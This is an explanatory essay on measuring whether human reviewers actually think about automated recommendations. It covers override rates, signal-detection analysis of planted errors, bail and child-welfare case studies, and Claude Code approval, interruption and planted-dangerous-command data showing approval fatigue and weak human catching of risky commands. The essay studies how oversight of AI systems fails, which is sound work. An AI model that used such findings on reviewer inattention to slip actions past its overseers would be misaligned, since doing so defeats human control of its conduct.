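# Measuring human cognitive engagement in automated decision systems

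## What cognitive engagement means and how it differs from attention, trust and reliance

In the study of automated decision systems, cognitive engagement is the mental work of judging whether a system's recommendation is right in the case at hand. Many of these systems produce a recommendation that a human reviewer can accept, change or stop. Examples include eligibility software in a welfare agency, a fraud model in a bank and a diagnostic tool in a hospital. Employers and lawmakers count on reviewers to catch the system's mistakes. But a reviewer can be present, busy and fully authorised to intervene without thinking about the case at all, and an observer often can't easily tell when this is happening.

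Suppose a benefits office uses a system that flags 1,000 claims a month for refusal, and 5% of the flags are wrong. A reviewer must confirm each flag before the office refuses the claim. A reviewer who confirmed every flag without reading the files would be right 950 times, and the other 50 claimants would lose money they are entitled to. A colleague who studied every file but recognised none of the errors would make the same decisions, even though only the colleague was engaged.

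The definition counts only thought about whether the decision in the case at hand is correct. Tidying the wording of a refusal letter does not count, even though it takes thought. Reflecting that the system is usually accurate does not count either, because the reviewer has not yet considered the claimant.

### A term from educational psychology

Researchers in education have studied cognitive engagement since the early 1990s, mostly by asking students about it. *Measuring Cognitive Engagement With Self-Report Scales* (Greene, 2015) reviews two decades of these questionnaires, which distinguish deep from shallow engagement. *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* (Fischer and Schraffenberger, 2025) describes deep engagement as active and intentional, and shallow engagement as actions "more mechanical than thoughtful", such as learning a passage by heart.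 A typical item on deep engagement has students rate whether they compared and contrasted different concepts.

*The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) sorts students' engagement into four modes according to what they visibly do. Students are passive when they only take in material, for example by listening to a lecture. They are active when they handle the material, for example by underlining or copying out steps. They are constructive when they produce something that goes beyond it, such as an explanation in their own words or a diagram the textbook lacks. They are interactive when two of them do this in dialogue, taking frequent turns and building on each other's contributions. Chi and Wylie predict that learning increases from the passive mode to the interactive, because the modes tend to trigger different mental processes: storing information in isolation, integrating it with prior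 knowledge, inferring something new from it, and inferring jointly with a partner.

The scheme fits the benefits office fairly well at first. Reading the flag and the file is passive, and ticking off each document as received is active. Recalculating the household's income from the payslips is constructive if the file doesn't already give that total, and arguing the claim through with a colleague is interactive. Chi and Wylie also note that some studies of computer-based learning call students engaged when they only look at the material and concentrate on it. In this scheme that is passive, the lowest mode, and an office that counted open files as engagement would also be measuring only that mode.

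But judging a machine's proposal differs from learning in ways that matter for measurement. A student can usually assume the textbook is right and gain by elaborating on it, whereas a reviewer cannot assume the flag is right. A reviewer who invents a plausible story in which a missing form proves concealment has produced something new, which counts as constructive, but hasn't tested anything. The student's goal is also to learn, while the reviewer's is to reach the right decision on the claim, which need not involve learning anything from it.

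Automation can also change the order in which a person works through a decision. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) divides a decision into gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option and carrying it out, stages that designers can automate to different degrees. When the system both analyses and selects, the person becomes a passive supervisor who starts from the conclusion and reasons backwards to see whether it makes sense. Holmberg and colleagues argue that this holds even when the interface makes reviewers commit to their own judgement first, because the system's analysis is still separate from theirs. The paper is a conceptual argument without an experiment, but it accurately describes the position of the benefits reviewer, who opens a file with the word "refuse" already on the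 screen.

For these reasons, education scales cannot be used here unchanged. Fischer and Schraffenberger found most of them too tied to coursework and have proposed items for a new scale. They consider a decision good if the decision-maker can give justified reasons of their own for it, which is close to what an appeals tribunal might want from the benefits reviewer.

### Neighbouring concepts

**Attention** is the concept closest to engagement. Engagement is hardly possible without it, but people can attend to information without engaging with it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) describes a classic way to keep operators attentive to a steady process, which is to make them keep a log, but notes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, a reviewer who copies a claimant's income from one box to another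 has paid at least some attention to the figure, but may never have considered whether it was monthly or annual.

**Effort** is harder to separate from engagement, because engagement is a kind of effort. Suppose a reviewer takes the refusal of a claim as settled and spends twenty minutes assembling grounds for it. This is strenuous mental work, all of it about the claim, but it falls outside the definition because nothing the reviewer found would have counted against the flag. Chi and Wylie draw a similar line when they require an activity to be relevant to the content. A student who is told to point at the important equations but points at random figures on the board gets no credit for the activity, despite moving just as much.

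**Trust** is an attitude, the expectation that the system will be right, while **reliance** is the behavior of acting on its recommendations. *Humans and Automation*, by Parasuraman and Riley, lists trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on whether people use automation, and warns that use is hard to predict because these influences interact and individuals differ widely. Engagement can occur at any level of trust. A reviewer may correctly believe that the system is right 95% of the time and still check every claim, because a wrong refusal can leave somebody unable to pay the rent. Another may distrust the system and reject every twentieth flag without opening the file.

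A reviewer who checks a correct flag thoroughly before confirming it and one who confirms it without looking show the same reliance on the system. Accepting the system's recommendation is correct for 950 of the 1,000 claims. Acceptance is overreliance only when the recommendation is wrong, and even then it does not prove disengagement, because people can check carefully and still miss errors.

**Situation awareness** means knowing the current state of the process one supervises. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in mind their predictions and decisions about the process rather than the raw readings. In the benefits office, a reviewer with situation awareness knows that the payroll feed failed on Tuesday and that the housing rules changed last week. That reviewer can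 still confirm Tuesday's flags without connecting them to the feed failure. A colleague just back from leave may examine the same claims very carefully without knowing that the feed failed.

People's intuitions about engagement differ most in cases involving **competence**. A diligent novice who reads every page and looks up the rules but misses all fifty errors is engaged, even though the claimants get no help. An expert glances at a claim for four seconds, sees that the system has counted one child's allowance twice, and stops the refusal. By the definition, the expert is engaged too, because they looked at a feature that separates a wrong flag from a right one. They needed little effort because they had years of practice.

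Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, similarly count it as a real decision when a person slams the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker. They also leave competence out of their definition of effective oversight, because they see it as making the conditions for effectiveness easier to meet, not as one of those conditions. The four-second expert is a difficult case because confirming a claim from habit also takes four seconds. A single claim may not be enough to distinguish the expert from someone confirming out of habit, but their results over many claims, both right and wrong, should be.

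**Legal authority**, finally, is the power to make a decision take effect. Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation and what could be done about it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Engagement is not one of these conditions, but is probably best understood as the work by which someone with self-control and fitting intentions gains epistemic access. Suppose a reviewer finds the wrong flags and overturns them, but the office's software issues the refusals anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options. This reviewer is engaged but powerless, while a manager who may cancel any refusal but never opens a file has power without engagement. What the law requires of reviewers is a separate question, and complying with a rule about who signs a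 decision does not establish that anyone thought about it.

### Why engagement fades when the system is reliable

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" remains the usual starting point. By an irony she means a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. Designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which decays without use. Knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through practice and feedback, so the first generation of supervisors can use what it learned as manual operators, but the next generation has no comparable experience. For example, a benefits reviewer hired to confirm flags may never learn to notice an odd income figure, as a reviewer who used to assess claims from scratch can.

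The office installs the system because it is supposed to decide better than the staff, yet it then asks the staff to check the system's decisions. Bainbridge observes that a person cannot follow in real time a computer that works faster and takes more factors into account, and can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions are "acceptable". Checking at that level encourages staff to ask whether a refusal looks plausible, and wrong refusals often look plausible.

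She also cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, according to which even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. This finding only partly fits the benefits office, because the reviewer gets a new file every few minutes and only wrong flags are rare. On an ordinary day more than nine flags in ten are right, and if errors fall at random, about one working day in thirteen has no wrong flags. Bainbridge's broader remark, that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period, applies more directly.

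Human-factors researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for what happens when people who have stopped doing a task lose track of its state and respond slowly or badly once the automation fails. A common explanation is that people shift from active to passive processing of information, a shift that Holmberg and colleagues also describe for recommendation systems. Competing tasks make this problem worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An example is a benefits reviewer who also answers the telephone.

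Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available evidence. Sterz and colleagues quote a common description of it, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that this is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for people to turn to other tasks. A long period without bad consequences, they note, can lead to what Parasuraman and Manzey call learned carelessness. In the benefits office, the bad consequences fall on the claimant, so the reviewer may go a long time without seeing any.

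Automation bias can also affect people who are thinking. Sterz and colleagues describe a related anchoring effect in court, where a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant selectively notices information that agrees with it. Similarly, a benefits reviewer may open a claimant's payslip, notice that it contradicts the flag, and conclude that the payslip must be out of date. More engagement would not necessarily prevent this mistake.

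### Construct and indicator

Engagement is what psychologists call a construct, a property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators. These include how long a file stays open, which documents a reviewer consults, the reasons they write down and their ratings on a questionnaire. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure built from indicators captures the concept it is meant to measure. A count of mouse clicks, for example, would be precise, but its validity as a measure of engagement would be very doubtful.

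Chi and Wylie call overt behaviour a good proxy for engagement, though "far from perfect", and claim only that a student is more likely to be thinking in the way the behaviour suggests. Behaviour can understate or overstate engagement. A student who seems only to underline key terms may be silently explaining the material to herself, while a student asked to write a summary, a constructive task, may delete some sentences and copy the rest. Chi and Wylie therefore call for examining the content of what students produce before classifying it. Greene, writing about self-report, similarly concluded that questionnaires had contributed a great deal but that researchers also needed other kinds of measure.

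Indicators also differ in what they are indicators of. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of people supervising a coding agent, separate three dimensions of oversight, and the distinction is useful well beyond programming:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people believe they evaluated the work.
- *Behavioural oversight* is the observable action by which they sought or evaluated evidence beyond what the system first gave them.
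- *Effective oversight* is whether their evaluation found the error and dealt with it.

In the benefits office, perceived, behavioural and effective oversight can easily differ on a single claim. Suppose the system has mistaken a one-off back payment for a monthly wage. A reviewer opens the payslip, sees the same large figure, overlooks the words "arrears, one-off" beneath it, confirms the refusal and would rate the check as thorough. Perceived and behavioural oversight are both high, but the claimant still loses the money. Another reviewer feels sorry for the claimant and overturns the flag without reading it. This should not count as effective oversight under the definition, because no evaluation took place. But Dissanayake and colleagues measure effective oversight by whether the error was resolved, so an office that scored its reviewers that way would record the second reviewer's decision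 as a success.

Effective oversight also applies to fewer cases than engagement, because it exists only where there is an error to find. On the 950 correctly flagged claims, the reviewer has no error to resolve, whether they think hard or not at all. The other fifty would be informative, but in ordinary work the office does not know which ones they are.

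## Overrides, rejections and interruptions as measures of engagement

An office that wants to know whether its reviewers are thinking usually starts with their decisions, because its software already stores them. An analyst can compute three rates from these records. The **override rate** is the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes. The **approval rate** is the share the reviewer accepts, so the two add up to 100% if every recommendation needs an answer. For systems that act without waiting for permission, the **interruption rate** is the share of the system's working periods that a person cuts short.

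Interruptions are unprompted, so someone who stops a running system was probably watching it, whereas a reviewer who clicks "accept" may only be dismissing a dialog box. But people also stop a system because it is slow or because they want to take a break. Override, rejection and interruption rates measure what people did with a recommendation, not whether they had thought about it.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

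Suppose Ruth and Colin each review 1,000 of the benefits office's flags, with 50 wrong flags in each set. Ruth overrides exactly the 50 wrong ones, while Colin overrides 50 at random. Both have an override rate of 5%, the same as the system's error rate. But Colin's overrides correct only 2.5 errors on average and reverse 47.5 correct decisions. That leaves him with an average of 905 correct decisions, while a colleague who confirmed every flag without reading it would get 950 right.

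Setting a target for overrides would not help. If the manager required staff to override at least 5% of flags, both Ruth and Colin would comply, but Colin would do much less work. The same problem arises wherever officials treat override frequency as a performance indicator.

The repair is to calculate the rate separately for wrong and right recommendations. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Then:

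override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An office that knows only the override rate and the error rate cannot work out how many errors a reviewer catches or how many correct flags the reviewer wrongly overrides, because very different reviewers can have the same override rate. Priya, a third reviewer, makes 50 overrides, catching 30 of the 50 errors and wrongly overriding 20 correct flags.

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals overridden (*h*) | Correct refusals overridden (*f*) | Override rate | Correct decisions |
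|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 950 (0%) | 5% | 1,000 |
| Priya | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 950 (2.1%) | 5% | 960 |
| Colin, on average | 2.5 of 50 (5%) | 47.5 of 950 (5%) | 5% | 905 |
| Confirms everything | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 950 (0%) | 0% | 950 |

If someone overrides at random, *h* and *f* differ only by chance, however often they override. A gap beyond chance means that the overrides depend on something connected with the error. The overall override rate is a poor measure of *h* when errors are rare. Catching all fifty errors instead of none raises the overall rate by five percentage points, but so does wrongly overriding about one in nineteen correct flags.

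Even the two conditional rates are only indicators of engagement. The diligent novice scores zero on both, as does a colleague who reads nothing. A reviewer who hears that the payroll feed failed on Tuesday and overrides all of Tuesday's flags without reading them may still show a healthy gap between the rates.

The larger practical difficulty for the office is finding out which flags were wrong. Complaints are a poor guide, because many claimants who wrongly lose money won't appeal, and those the office pays by mistake have no reason to get in touch. The office could instead ask experienced assessors to decide a random sample of claims from scratch. But 200 of one reviewer's flags would contain only about ten errors, and if the reviewer had caught six of them, the 95% confidence interval for *h* would run from roughly 31% to 83%. In some fields no assessor could supply the answer, because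 it depends on what a parent or a defendant does months later.

### Graded judgements and appropriate reliance

Some recommendations are numbers, and a reviewer can move part of the way towards a number. Psychologists who study how people take advice ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and then ask for a final estimate. From these they calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

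Suppose a benefits reviewer estimates a household's monthly income at £1,200, sees that the system puts it at £1,600, and settles on £1,300. The weight of advice is the £100 change divided by the £400 gap between the first estimate and the advice, or 0.25. The weight is 0 if the reviewer keeps the first estimate, 1 if the reviewer adopts the system's figure, and negative if the reviewer moves away from that figure. When the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and gives no measurement.

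Whether 0.25 is a good value depends on the true income. If it is £1,600, the reviewer should have moved further towards the system's figure. If it is £1,200 and the system has counted a back payment as wages, the reviewer moved £100 in the wrong direction. An average weight can mislead in the same way as the override rate. A reviewer who always moves halfway towards the system's figure has an average weight of 0.5, but so does one who moves nine-tenths of the way towards correct figures and one-tenth of the way towards incorrect ones, if the two are equally common. The weight of advice therefore also needs separate averages for correct and incorrect advice.

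Measures of appropriate reliance apply this idea to yes-or-no decisions, using the cases in which the reviewer's first verdict differed from the system's. One measure, often called relative AI reliance, is how often reviewers who were wrong at first switched to a correct recommendation. The other, relative self-reliance, is how often reviewers who were right at first kept their verdict despite a wrong recommendation.

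Suppose a reviewer records a first verdict on 200 claims and disagrees with the system on 40 of them. The system is right about 30 of the 40, and the reviewer switches to its verdict on 24 of those, a relative AI reliance of 80%. The reviewer is right about the other 10 and keeps the first verdict on 4, a relative self-reliance of 40%. If someone switched on a fixed share of disagreements regardless of who was right, the two scores would add up to about 100%. This reviewer's scores add up to 120%, so the switching is related to who was right, but not strongly.

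These measures leave out every claim on which the reviewer and the system made the same mistake, which is a large part of what an office would worry about. They also require a first verdict, which the benefits office does not collect. Asking reviewers for one would probably make them think more than usual, so the results might not describe ordinary work.

### A scoring error in child-welfare screening

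Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created something close to a ground truth. In August 2016 the county began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a computer-generated risk score for most calls, to help them decide whether to "screen in" a call, or send a social worker to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected how likely the children were to be placed outside the home or referred again. If the part of the score that predicts placement reached 18, the software labelled the call a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

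The county later discovered that faulty database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff had seen some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores that the model should have produced, using data on 11,802 referrals in which the worker had a real choice.

Staff screened in 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label and overrode the other 34%. Where the fault had caused the label, they screened in only 57% and overrode 43%. The 34% is an average over mistaken and correct labels, so staff must have overridden correct labels less than 34% of the time. Colin's overrides lack this gap between *h* and *f*.

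Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose proper score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the calls they investigated with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline staff had noticed a real difference between the calls. The pattern was much weaker for overestimated scores, except at the top of the scale.

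A worker who ignored the score would produce similar gaps by listening to the caller and reading the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked whether staff used the tool. The overall share of calls screened in stayed at about 45% after the tool was introduced, but it rose from 58% to 71% among calls that properly belonged in the mandatory group. So the score did influence staff, and they still weighed other evidence against it. It is unknown whether any of them realised that a particular score was miscalculated. The corrected score is itself a prediction, so the study is better evidence of how staff coped with a computing fault than of how they handled the model's ordinary mistakes.

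Hotline staff may override the score without disagreeing with it. They also consider recent investigations and the agency's resources, so a worker can accept that a family is at high risk and still decide that another visit would add nothing. For this reason, De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating adherence as a measure of trust.

They also point out that these workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed and could still open the original records. It is not known whether staff hired later would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same question about the second generation of plant operators.

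### Judges setting bail

Bail decisions are harder to study because the judge's decision affects which outcomes can be observed. Researchers can see whether a released defendant misses a court date or commits a new offence, but they cannot see whether a detained defendant would have done so, and therefore whether detention was necessary.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the detention recommendations and 12% of the release recommendations, or 18% overall.

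Some of these overrides might reflect only a judge's wish to release more people, or fewer, than the algorithm's designers intended. Such a judge could agree entirely with the algorithm about who is riskier than whom. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 83% of defendants, the comparison is with a hypothetical court that releases the 83% with the lowest risk scores. The measure of the judge's skill is then:

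Δ*M* = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released

Misconduct here means missing a court appearance or being rearrested. A positive Δ*M* means that the judge's discretion made the decisions less accurate.

The second term is hard to estimate because some of the people whom the algorithm would have released were in jail. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers looked at how misconduct rose or fell with a judge's release rate, and extended that line to a judge who releases everybody. That point on the line estimates the misconduct rate of the whole group, including those who were in jail. If the researchers had instead only assumed the best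 and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" estimates that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

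Judges who outperformed the algorithm and judges who did not overrode it at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A court administrator who ranked the judges by override rate would therefore have learned almost nothing about whose overrides to trust.

Many of these judges had results like Colin's, but this doesn't mean they decided as he did. They seem to have made poor use of information that the algorithm lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence on pretrial release. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race as far more important than the accurate judges did. The accurate judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial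 resources. Some of this involved thinking about the defendant in front of them, so poor overrides don't prove disengagement.

Angelova and colleagues assume that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city limits judges to that aim, but a judge who pursued another would look unskilled in the estimates. The results were similar under several definitions of misconduct and within groups of defendants by race, age and charge, which makes it less likely that other aims explain the apparent lack of skill. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025 with the same main findings.

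Later work on bail has found that override rates also respond to judges' incentives. The follow-up paper *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive partisan election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Fewer overrides are therefore not necessarily a sign of complacency, since these judges were probably responding to voters.

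Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges are less liable for a mistake when they can point to the algorithm's recommendation. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the same bank, also reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even though the underlying predictions stayed the same. A judge who accepts such a recommendation may have thought carefully about the defendant, about press coverage of a mistake, or about both.

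### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

The largest published records of people approving and interrupting an AI system come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans.

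Anthropic reads the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. The company was arguing for a mode in which an automated classifier replaces most of these prompts, so it had a reason to favour that reading. Users' settings give the reading some support. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands, and most of these permissions were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Many users evidently did not want the agent to ask. The approval rate covers only the prompts that users still receive, so it does not reflect sessions that skip them.

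But most prompts may deserve approval, as Anthropic acknowledges. A perfect reviewer's approval rate equals the share of commands that are safe. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%, and users who approve 97% would be refusing six times as many commands as necessary. The approval rate alone cannot show whether users approve by reflex or because the commands are safe. That requires independent knowledge of which commands were dangerous, as in the controlled test that Anthropic ran with paid testers.

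The difference in rejection rates between commands and plans seems to be better evidence, because users review both in the same product. Anthropic takes it to mean that users scrutinise plans more, but part of the difference may arise because a plan contains many steps and one bad step is enough for a user to reject it. If a user objected to each step independently 3% of the time, they would reject about 39% of sixteen-step plans without any extra scrutiny. Users may also reject a plan because it reminds them of something they forgot to ask for.

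A third reading is that users have moved their attention from single commands to the plan. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this shift as the purpose of the company's planning feature, and says that users most want to exercise judgement over strategy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support. Across about 400,000 sessions, a classifier attributed to users about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who has thought hard about a plan could reasonably approve its commands with little further thought, and their approval rate would look the same as that of someone who had never read the plan.

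Interruptions complicate measurement further because experienced users can interrupt more often while also using automatic approval more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this figure exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

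Experienced users appear to be checking less if we look only at automatic approvals, but more if we look only at interruptions. Anthropic concludes that they have changed their strategy. A beginner who approves each action can object at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic also lists other explanations. The product's default settings push beginners towards approving each action, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input.

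Whether interruptions rise or fall with experience can also depend on whether they are counted per turn or per action. If experienced users' turns contain more actions, there are more opportunities to interrupt in each turn, and the rate per turn could rise while the rate per action fell. The study of 400,000 sessions provides indirect evidence that turns differ in this way. One prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about twelve when the user seemed to be an expert, but expertise at a task is different from experience with the tool. People who reach 750 sessions also chose to keep using the agent, and they may have worked differently from the start.

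Interventions can also fall while results improve. Among Anthropic employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The employees may have been watching less closely, or they may have had less to correct.

Why users interrupt is more informative than how often they do. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which comes closest to engagement with the agent's work. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% of cases users had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements. If these proportions also hold for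 experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3 turns out of 100, and they will have read some of the other 97 closely and found nothing wrong.

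## Catching planted errors

The benefits office doesn't know which of its flags are wrong, but it can add some wrong ones itself. A **planted error**, or seeded error, is a known mistake added to a reviewer's work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Programmers have long planted faults in software to check whether their tests detect them.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe the method for organisations that rely on human checking. In the benefits office, it could work like this:

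1. The office chooses a class of error, such as a one-off back payment that the system has mistaken for a monthly wage.
2. Experienced assessors decide a batch of claims from scratch, so that the office knows the right answer to each.
3. For the planted errors, the office takes claims that deserve payment and attaches a refusal flag based on the chosen mistake. For the clean cases, it takes claims that the system was right to flag.
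4. It mixes both into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which they are.
5. It counts the hits (planted errors that the reviewer overrides) and the false alarms (clean cases that the reviewer overrides).
6. It withdraws every planted refusal before a letter reaches a claimant.

Ordinary flags would make poor clean cases because about 5% of them are wrong, so the office would record some correct overrides as false alarms. The clean cases should also resemble the planted ones. If only the planted claims showed an unusually high income, a reviewer could get a perfect score by overriding every high-income case. The office should include clean cases where the claimant really earns that much each month, so that reviewers have to read the payslip to tell the two apart.

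### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists analyse hits and false alarms with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people distinguish wrong flags from right ones and how readily they object. The theory assumes that each flag arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer, who objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. In the standard version, suspicion follows a bell curve for right flags and another, of the same width but centred higher, for wrong flags. **Sensitivity**, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

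Nobody can observe the curves, but the office can work back to them from the two rates. Let z(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area below it, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. If the threshold lies *k* standard deviations above the centre for right flags, then z(false-alarm rate) is −*k* and z(hit rate) is d′ − *k*. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

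d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The **criterion**, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves:

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion, *c*, is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object and negative when the reviewer objects readily. A reviewer who catches 50% of planted errors and overrides 5% of clean cases has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or about 1.64, and a *c* of 0.82.

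| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects very rarely | 24.8% | 1% | 1.64 | 1.50 |
| Worked example | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Objects fairly readily | 78.9% | 20% | 1.64 | 0.02 |
| Priya | 60% | 2.1% | 2.29 | 0.89 |
| Colin | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.64 |
| Objects to 99% of everything | 99% | 99% | 0 | −2.33 |

The reviewer who catches 78.9% of the planted errors and the one who catches 24.8% are equally good at telling wrong flags from right ones. They differ only in how suspicious they must be before they object. An office that looked only at hits would mistakenly think the first reviewer was three times as good as the second.

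A reviewer who objects to everything gets a hit rate of 100%, which is why Gan and Gan insist on recording false alarms. The reviewer's false-alarm rate is also 100%, so they have shown no sensitivity. Analysts can't calculate d′ directly from these rates because z(100%) is infinite, so they usually move such extreme rates slightly away from 0% or 100% first.

Analysts who use d′ assume that the two curves are equally wide. If wrong flags vary more than right ones in how suspicious they look, d′ changes with the criterion, and analysts need a different index.

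A good d′ does not guarantee good decisions either. On the office's 1,000 flags, the reviewer in the worked example would catch 25 errors but override 47 or 48 correct flags. The reviewer would therefore make about 928 correct decisions, while a colleague who confirms every flag would make 950. The office might still prefer this reviewer if it thinks a wrong refusal is much worse than a wrong payment.

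### How many errors to plant

Suppose a reviewer catches 6 out of 20 planted errors. The hit rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 52%. To estimate a hit rate of 30% to within five percentage points, the office would need about 320 planted errors. At two a day, planting 20 takes two working weeks and planting 320 takes about eight months, by which time the reviewer may have changed.

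The false-alarm rate also adds uncertainty. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases give the d′ in the worked example a standard error of about 0.25 and a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 2.1. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases when false alarms are rare.

The office can reach a large sample sooner by pooling its reviewers' results. Sixteen reviewers with 20 planted errors each would give it 320. A pooled test can show that the office has a problem, but not which reviewers are missing the errors. If the overall catch rate is 30%, all sixteen might be catching about 30%, or five might be catching nearly everything while the other eleven catch almost nothing.

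### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published a large pooled test in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one of the usual permission prompts was altered to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt was different, so approving it did no harm.

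The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% interval roughly 12% to 16%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 it let through, so they would have added little as a second check.

Anthropic used these results to support making auto mode the default, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The testers worked in a test environment, and developers who risk losing their own files might look harder. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which would tend to make them more careful than usual.

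Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their d′ from it. This matters most for the decline during sessions. If testers refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.93 to 0.24, meaning that they became much worse at recognising danger. But if their refusals of harmless commands dropped from 3% to 0.5% over the session, their d′ stayed at about 0.93, meaning that they were just as able to recognise danger but less willing to refuse commands of any kind.

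The decline might also partly reflect who the testers were. People who approve quickly get through more prompts, so they would be over-represented among testers who had already answered 50, unless the vendor randomised when the planted command appeared.

### Misses by people who were thinking

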